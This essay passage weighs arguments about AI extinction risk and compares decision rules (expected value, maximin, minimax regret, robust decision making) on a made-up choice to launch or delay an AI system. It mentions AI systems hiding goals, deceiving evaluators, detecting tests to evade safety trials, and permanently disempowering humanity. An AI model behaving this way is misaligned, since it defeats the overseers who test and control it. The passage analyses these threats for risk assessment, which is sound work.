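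The larger weakness is that milder theories also predict some bad behaviour. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI systems have lethal hidden drives and a 70 percent chance that their flaws are serious but fixable. If incidents like these are 95 percent likely in the first case and 80 percent likely in the second, seeing them raises the probability of lethal hidden drives only from 30 percent to about 34 percent.

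Good behaviour is also weak evidence about an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chatbot produces friendly words because developers trained it until it did. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be equally suspicious of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. But people trust the co-worker because they know a lot about human beings, who very rarely poison the people they work with. A polite candidate at a job interview is a closer comparison, since almost every candidate has a reason to be polite.

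When an outcome really is an easy call, forecasters can usually predict intermediate stages too. Climate scientists who predict the temperature in 2100 also predict it for 2040, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. MIRI makes some predictions of this kind. It expects AI systems to act in a more goal-directed way as they get better at long tasks, and to become better at deceiving their evaluators. So it's wrong to say that the theory can't be tested at all. But both predictions could come true in a world where people kept control, so confirming them wouldn't justify near-certainty about extinction.

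Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that inconclusive evidence is a problem with the evidence, not with the idea. He is right, so the lack of a record can't make extinction unlikely, though it does limit how sure anyone should be.

### Is survival a narrow target?

Defenders of the book also reply that the conclusion doesn't depend on one chain of reasoning. MIRI argues that developers can't see what goals a network has, that training shapes only its outward behaviour, and that companies aren't taking the problem seriously enough. Harms adds that even if AI systems are obedient, someone could use one to build a biological weapon, or people could gradually lose out to AI in ordinary competition.

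Separate routes to disaster raise the total risk, but MIRI's reasons for expecting AI systems to have the wrong goals aren't independent. If training gave these systems roughly the values developers intended, it would matter much less that nobody could inspect those values, or that some companies were careless.

These considerations seem to support the same conclusion largely because Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity survives in few of the possible outcomes. They think only a tiny fraction of the drives that training might produce would be compatible with human flourishing. On this view, predicting disaster is like predicting that a lottery ticket will lose.

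Counting possibilities is evidence only if someone knows how to weigh them. Physicists can do this for the ice cube, because they have a well-tested rule for how probable each arrangement of its molecules is, and vastly more of the possible arrangements are melted than intact. There is no such rule for an AI system's goals, and the count depends on how a person divides up the outcomes. Almost no random string of a hundred letters is readable English, but language models routinely produce readable English because developers trained them to.

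Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers can check whether a text is English, but can't check whether a system's goals will remain safe once it is powerful. Their supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and it would paint the barn in each case. This is a much better argument than the counting argument, because it identifies goals that are hard to tell apart in training. It also makes the dispute about how training carries over to new situations, which researchers can study by experiment.

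The width of the target also depends on what counts as hitting it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a likely result is that AI systems take nearly everything but leave people alive and comfortable. That might require only a slight concern for human welfare, since the systems would give up very little by leaving people the Earth, which receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If this is right, survival is a much wider target than continued human control. But humanity would have permanently lost most of its prospects, so this would still be an existential catastrophe.

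The book's forecast therefore depends mostly on the inference that a system whose goals developers can't reliably choose will end up with goals that lead it to kill everyone. The chess comparison supports only the separate claim that a sufficiently capable system with such goals would probably win.

### How much confidence the argument can support

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. If the three premises about capability, goals and correction each have a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before, their combined probability is 73 percent. An estimate of 90 percent would require a probability of about 96.5 percent for each premise, or substantial added probability from other routes to extinction.

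Harms explains that Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they spent years searching for a solution and didn't find one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a solution if one existed. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent credence that developers could find a workable solution in time. If the search had a 50 percent chance of finding a solution that existed, its failure lowers that credence to 33 percent. To lower it to 10 percent, the search would need to have had an 89 percent chance. That seems high for a small field that, for most of those years, didn't have very capable systems to experiment on.

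Readers of the book have not done that search. Harms thinks that a non-expert who is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading it is probably making a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave anyone extremely confident. Mowshowitz's *Book review* accepts the book's thesis but adds "probably" before "dies".

Allowing for error in the argument, as in the collider example, gives a similar result. Suppose a reader would put the risk at 95 percent if the argument is sound and 5 percent if it is not. If they give the argument a 50 percent chance of being sound, their overall estimate is 50 percent. To get above 90 percent, they would have to be about 94 percent sure that the argument is sound, which is hard to justify while the premise about goals remains so disputed.

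Bentham's Bulldog rejects much of the book's reasoning and puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6 percent. He still thinks his readers are much more likely to die that way than in a car accident, and encourages them to work on preventing it.

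## One AI decision under competing rules for unknown odds

A government deciding whether to allow a new AI system might find that estimates of 2.6 and 90 percent for the chance of catastrophe are both high enough to justify waiting. Estimates of 0.4 and 3 percent are much closer together but can lead to opposite decisions.

Suppose the government can let a company proceed with a powerful system or make it delay. In this made-up example, proceeding gains 1 if all goes well and loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, and delaying gives 0. The values measure how good or bad each outcome is, everything included. If *p* is the chance that proceeding causes a catastrophe, the expected value of proceeding is

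(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 = 1 − 101*p*

This is zero when *p* is 1/101, or about 1 percent. The two medians from the 2022 tournament fall on either side. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, proceeding is worth +0.62, and at the AI experts' 3 percent it is worth −2.03. (Those forecasts covered extinction from any AI by 2100, so using them for a single system is only a convenience.)

The result depends just as much on the assumption that a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the gain is good. If it were 10 times as bad, the break-even probability would be about 9 percent, and the government should proceed under either median. If it were 1,000 times as bad, the break-even probability would be about 0.1 percent, and the government should delay under either median. The medians lead to different decisions only when the loss is between about 32 and 262 times the gain.

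### One credence or a range

A government that follows expected utility theory uses a single credence and picks the option with the higher expected value. If it doesn't know which forecasters to trust, it can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely it thinks that group is to be right. If it thinks the superforecasters are three times as likely as the experts to be right, its credence is about 1.04 percent, and it should delay, though by a narrow margin. Delay becomes the better option once the experts' estimate has a weight of 23 percent.

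But it may have no good reason to choose a weight of 25 percent rather than 15 percent, and at 15 percent it should proceed. People who find this choice arbitrary have proposed rules that use the whole range of credences, here from 0.38 to 3 percent.

The best-known rule comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). For each option, the government finds the lowest expected value under any credence in the range, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest expected value of proceeding is −2.03 and delaying is worth 0, so the government delays. The rule also accounts for the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. It allows some uncertain options, and with a range from 0.38 to 0.9 percent the government would proceed. But the value the rule assigns to proceeding depends only on the upper end of the range. With a range from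 0.01 to 1.1 percent the government would delay, although nearly every credence in that range favours proceeding.

Maximality, a more permissive rule, excludes an option only if some other option is better under every credence in the range. Proceeding is better at 0.38 percent and delaying is better at 3 percent, so the government may do either. It may not skip a safety check that costs nothing and lowers the risk, because skipping it is worse whatever the odds. The economist Truman Bewley added that people should keep to the status quo unless a change is better under every credence. To apply this rule, the government has to decide whether the status quo is keeping the system switched off or letting companies launch what they like.

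Maximality can also permit options that look like mistakes. Suppose a limited launch has half the expected value of a full one, minus 0.1 for the trouble of organising it. It is worth about +0.21 at 0.38 percent and −1.1 at 3 percent. It is never the best option, but maximality permits it because neither proceeding nor delaying beats it at both ends of the range. Tossing a coin between proceeding and delaying would be better by 0.1 under every credence. Thornley made the general point in an essay that won a 2026 competition on the Effective Altruism Forum (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

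Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, gives a definite answer more often. The regret of an option is how much worse it does than the best option under the same credence. A government following this rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Proceeding has a regret of 2.03 if the experts are right, and delaying has a regret of 0.62 if the superforecasters are right, so the government delays.

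In this example, minimax regret means acting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 1.69 percent. It can therefore disagree with the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, which uses the worst case. If the range were instead 0.01 to 1.5 percent, the largest regret would be about 0.52 for proceeding and 0.99 for delaying, so the government should proceed under minimax regret but delay under the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule.

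Oddly, under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice even if that option is rejected. Suppose someone proposes a crash redesign that is worth −3 at the bottom of this last range and +1 at the top. The government won't choose the redesign, because its regret at the bottom is too large. But adding it raises the regret of proceeding at the top to about 1.52, while the maximum regret of delaying is now 1, so the government switches from proceeding to delaying.

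### Looking for a better option

All these rules take the options as given. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed a method for improving the options, called robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test a plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the ones in which it does badly, revise the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well across many models, even if it is the best in none.

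An analyst might suggest a trial that costs 0.1 and catches some dangerous systems before they do harm. If the trial finds a danger, the government stops the launch. The table uses three possible risks and two guesses about how well the trial detects danger.

| Chance of catastrophe without a trial | Proceed | Delay | Trial that catches 90% | Trial that catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | +0.62 | 0 | +0.86 | +0.71 |
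| 3% | −2.03 | 0 | +0.57 | −0.63 |
| 10% | −9.1 | 0 | −0.20 | −4.2 |

If a plan is tolerable only when its expected loss never exceeds 1, the better trial is tolerable and the weaker one is not, because its expected loss exceeds 1 in the last row. At a risk of 3 percent, a trial has to catch about 71 percent of dangerous systems to be better than delay. So the government can investigate how often tests miss a dangerous system, and it may make more progress on that than on estimating the chance of extinction.

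The method still requires judgement about which models to include and what counts as tolerable. A critic could add a row with a 30 percent risk in which even the better trial fails. The number of models in which a plan succeeds isn't a probability, because an analyst can always add more models of the kind they like.

### Does assuming the worst make anyone safer?

Nate Soares's alarm about AI comes from his high credence that it will kill everyone, not from a worst-case rule. He rejected one such rule, the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, in *Knightian uncertainty*, a 2014 blog post. His main example is a game with two boxes, each with two drawers. The player picks drawer A or B without knowing which box is in play.

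| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average +$3) | +$2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average +$5) | +$10 |

Most people would choose drawer B and get a few free dollars. Someone who follows the worst-case rule compares the lowest possible average payoffs, $3 for A and $2 for B, and chooses A, which loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. The rule makes them cautious only about which box they face, so they can still accept a very risky gamble inside it. In the AI example, a government following the rule would accept a firmly established 0.9 percent chance of catastrophe but reject a chance known only to lie between 0.01 and 1.1 percent.

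Soares thinks caution belongs in the values. If losing $1,000 would be a disaster for the player, they should count it as one, and ordinary expected utility will then lead them to avoid drawer A. A government that finds 0.9 percent frightening should likewise ask whether 100 understates the loss.

A defender of the rule can use this remedy to weaken the example. If the dollar amounts already measured everything the player cares about, choosing drawer A would no longer be reckless. The remaining objection would be that A is worth 4 on average and B is worth 6, if both boxes are equally likely, which still counts against the rule but much less strongly.

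Soares also returns to the tennis match in which one player is far better but nobody knows which. If the match is already over, someone might say that their credence in either player's victory should be 0 or 1, but that they don't know which. Under the rule, they would refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of their choice. They could avoid this by tossing a fair coin to choose the player, which gives them an even chance of winning the bet, whoever won the match. But once the coin has landed, they would back out under the same rule, so they need some way to commit themselves beforehand.

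His deeper complaint is that the rule treats part of a person's ignorance as if it were a hostile force in the world, and that nothing determines which part. Researchers who still use worst-case reasoning have tried to limit it. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents a theory of learning and decision built on imprecise probability. Its defenders explain that the agent has ordinary probabilities for many hypotheses and assumes the worst only about whatever each hypothesis leaves open. For example, one hypothesis may put a low ceiling on the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds, so the agent doesn't plan everything around that risk. As the agent learns, less remains open. This is a better answer to the objection that the rule is paranoid than to the objection that it is arbitrary, because someone still has to write the hypotheses.

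Soares accepts worst-case reasoning against a real opponent, and a dangerous AI system might be one. If such systems can tell when people are testing them, they can partly control what share of them a trial catches. The government would then have good reason to use the 50 percent column of the trial table, or something worse. It has no similar reason to assume the worst about how hard AI safety is in general, because no opponent controls that difficulty.

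### When delay has its own unknown risk

So far we have assumed that delay carries no risk, but a less careful rival might launch a similar system in the meantime. Suppose that a catastrophe caused by the rival also counts as a loss of 100, and that delay without a catastrophe still has a value of 0.

If the rival is equally careful and has a 50 percent chance of launching, delay carries half the risk of proceeding. If the rival's system is also twice as dangerous, delay carries the same risk as proceeding. With *p* again between 0.38 and 3 percent, the rules give these verdicts:

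| Rule | Delay is safe | Delay has half the risk | Delay has the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.38% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| Expected value at 3% | Delay | Delay | Proceed |
| Highest worst-case expected value | Delay | Delay | Proceed |
| Not beaten under every credence | Either | Either | Proceed |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Proceed | Proceed |

Only the superforecasters' verdict is the same throughout. Every verdict in favour of delay depends on delay lowering the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. In the last column, delay doesn't lower the chance at all, so the rules agree even though nobody knows *p*, as in Cowen's argument about stasis.

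The rules agree there only if the two risks are linked. If the government thinks the rival's risk could be anything from 0.2 to 4 percent, regardless of its own system's risk, the worst case is −4 for delay and −2.03 for proceeding, so the worst-case rule favours proceeding. If the government thinks the rival's risk is at most 1 percent, the rule favours delay. Someone can therefore get the verdict they want from this rule by describing a bad enough scenario for the other option.

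The rival can reason in the same way. If two governments each proceed because the other might, together they create the danger they both cite. Governments can sometimes change a rival's plans, though a single company can't do much about them. An agreement that cut the rival's chance of launching to 10 percent would bring the break-even probability back down to about 1.1 percent, close to its original level.

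### Ruin and fat tails

Some people skip the comparison and argue that unknown odds are themselves a reason to stop. Cowen made the opposite inference, from "nobody can foresee it" to "it is unlikely".

Taleb and four co-authors made the most influential argument of this kind in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), which was mainly about genetically modified crops. They separate harms that stay local from ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. People can learn from local harms and weigh them against benefits. A small chance of ruin is different because it accumulates each time people take it. If each launch of an AI system had an independent 0.38 percent chance of ending everything, the chance of ruin would be

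1 − 0.9962<sup>100</sup> ≈ 32 percent

after a hundred launches, and about 85 percent after five hundred. Taleb and his co-authors therefore want anyone who proposes such an activity to prove that it is safe, and don't accept a lack of evidence of harm as proof.

This is a good reason to evaluate the whole series of launches instead of approving each one at +0.62, but expected utility can account for this. A catastrophe that also destroys the benefits of every later launch may well be a loss of more than 100. If the loss is more than 262, even the first launch has negative expected utility at a 0.38 percent chance of catastrophe.

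The ruin argument supports a ban only under three assumptions. The first is that the risk per launch doesn't fall quickly, since if it halved each time, the total could never exceed about 0.76 percent. The second is that ruin is a real possibility, not just one that can't be ruled out, because nobody can prove that any activity has exactly zero chance of causing it. The third is that the ban itself doesn't carry a similar risk of ruin. When a rival is likely to launch anyway, both launching and banning would need to be proved safe, and neither can be.

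The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, under his assumptions, doubt about a model can make the expected loss infinite. Suppose each step up in severity makes the loss ten times larger. If each step is also a hundred times less likely, the contributions to the expected loss are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and they add up to about 1.1. If each step is only five times less likely, the contributions are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum grows without limit.

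Doubt about the model can turn the first case into the second. Extreme events are extremely rare under a bell curve whose spread is known. If people have to estimate the spread from limited data, they must average over narrow and wide curves, and nearly all the probability far from the centre comes from the wide ones. More data helps, but a finite record never fully excludes the widest curves. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing.

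William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and society treats the approach to zero consumption as infinitely bad. Such a society would give up nearly everything it owned to remove even the tiniest chance of an asteroid impact, which no real society does. Weitzman, who didn't take the infinity literally, thought it showed how much the answer depends on where analysts cap the loss, a choice they seldom discuss.

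The loss in the AI example is capped at 100, so Weitzman's mechanism can affect the decision only by raising *p*. If doubt about the model doubled the superforecasters' figure to 0.76 percent, the government should still proceed. An automatic ban would require the possible loss from proceeding to be unlimited and the losses from delay to have a thinner tail. If both options had an infinite expected loss, they couldn't be ranked by expected loss, just as rival gods in Pascal's wager can't be ranked by expected value.

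### Outcomes nobody has listed

Each rule so far requires a list of outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), study decisions in which the list is incomplete, a condition they call limited awareness. They count a person as aware of a possibility if the person could take it into account in the decision without further evidence or reflection. A scientist who lacks the concept of a possibility and a commuter who forgot about the road works therefore both have limited awareness.

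One example is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that might eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. But the moth could also become a pest and eat native plants, and there might be a chemical treatment that nobody has thought of. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it destroyed the cactus, but some other imported predators turned out badly. People can also be right for incomplete reasons. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over coal didn't know that it had a smaller effect on the climate, which may now be the best argument for it.

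Nobody can predict which possibility they will think of next. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can still predict that they will think of something, and can plan for it without departing far from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that one in ten past AI launches had an important effect nobody had listed, and that these surprises were equally often worth +5 and −5. On average they change nothing. But if the government can stop a launch when the surprise is bad and let it continue when it is good, the surprises are worth

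0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25

which is more than the 0.1 that the trial costs. The government needs to know roughly how often surprises happen and how large they are, but not what they will be. It also has to be able to stop in time, which is exactly what people who fear a hidden, hostile system doubt.

Sometimes the list of possibilities is too poor for any of these rules to be useful. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, a blog post by Violet Hour, describes someone at a poker table who has never heard of card games. They could assign probabilities to their confused ideas about what is going on and pick the action with the highest expected value, but they would do better to ask what the rules are. For this reason, Violet Hour is sceptical of most forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

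DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues for the much more radical conclusion that nobody is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring any action to any other. Acting on impartial grounds means trying to do what is best for everyone, everywhere, for all time. To prefer one action on those grounds, people would need some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. DiGiovanni thinks people's grasp of the far future is too coarse for such an expectation, partly because they keep discovering considerations that reverse earlier conclusions. They could still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion.

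DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. He says that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly, and that each new discovery would upset the balance anyway. He also answers the objection that everyone has to choose something, saying that being forced to choose doesn't provide an impartial reason for the choice.

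*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that the argument treats a hard question as an unanswerable one. People often can't explain how they should arrive at a number, but one answer may still be better supported than another. For instance, it seems reasonable to expect that starting a nuclear war would be bad for the world overall, and the post describes this as more likely to be true than all of DiGiovanni's premises together. It also suggests that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects.

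A commenter imagined a double of the post's author who thinks nuclear war would be good in the long run because the survivors might become more peaceful. The commenter asked why anyone should trust the author more than the double. The author answered that no neutral procedure can settle this, and that people have to look at the claims themselves. That answer is fair, but looking at the claims works much better for nuclear war than for a close question, such as whether delaying an AI system would help people living a million years from now.

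The 2026 competition asked for criticisms of this argument and received 76 essays. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that a preference can be justified to a degree. One possible measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The expected value of proceeding ranges from −2.03 to +0.62 and that of delaying is always 0, so proceeding scores about −0.53 against delay. A score of −1 would mean that delay was at least as good under every credence, so −0.53 is a moderate preference for delay, whereas maximality gives no preference. The other runner-up argued for judging a choice person by person and leaving out people for whom nobody can say whether it is good or bad. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges, including DiGiovanni, liked parts of these essays but gave no one the larger prize of up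 to $50,000.

How much of this matters to a government depends on what the 1 and the 100 measure. If they measure the effects on people now alive and their children, the government's question is much narrower, and DiGiovanni's argument doesn't show that it is clueless about the answer. If they cover the whole future of the universe, he would deny that anyone can justify such numbers. Advocates who multiply a small risk by trillions of future lives therefore have to answer his argument, but those who fear for the eight billion people alive today mostly don't.

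### Which rule for which kind of doubt

When the evidence shows that a catastrophe has a low probability, the choice of rule hardly matters. If the range is 0.1 to 0.2 percent and delay is safe, the government should proceed under every rule in the example. Expected utility with one credence is the simplest rule, and the others add nothing here. The rules lead to different decisions only when the range includes the break-even point, so anyone who says the odds are unknown should first check whether any plausible odds would change the decision.

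If nobody can forecast the event and the range does include that point, maximality is a good way to discard bad options, but the government needs another rule to choose among the rest. Minimax regret seems a better default than the worst-case rule because it counts the losses from waiting as well as those from going ahead. The worst-case rule is better when an opponent helps determine the outcome. For outcomes missing from the list, none of these rules is much use by itself, and the government should pay more for options it can reverse.

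People who doubt a model should use expected utility if they can say roughly how likely each model is to be right, as Ord and colleagues did for the collider. If they can't, robust decision making at least shows which assumptions a plan depends on. In the trial example, a government that believed the 3 percent estimate should spend its money on finding out whether the tests catch more than 71 percent of dangerous systems.
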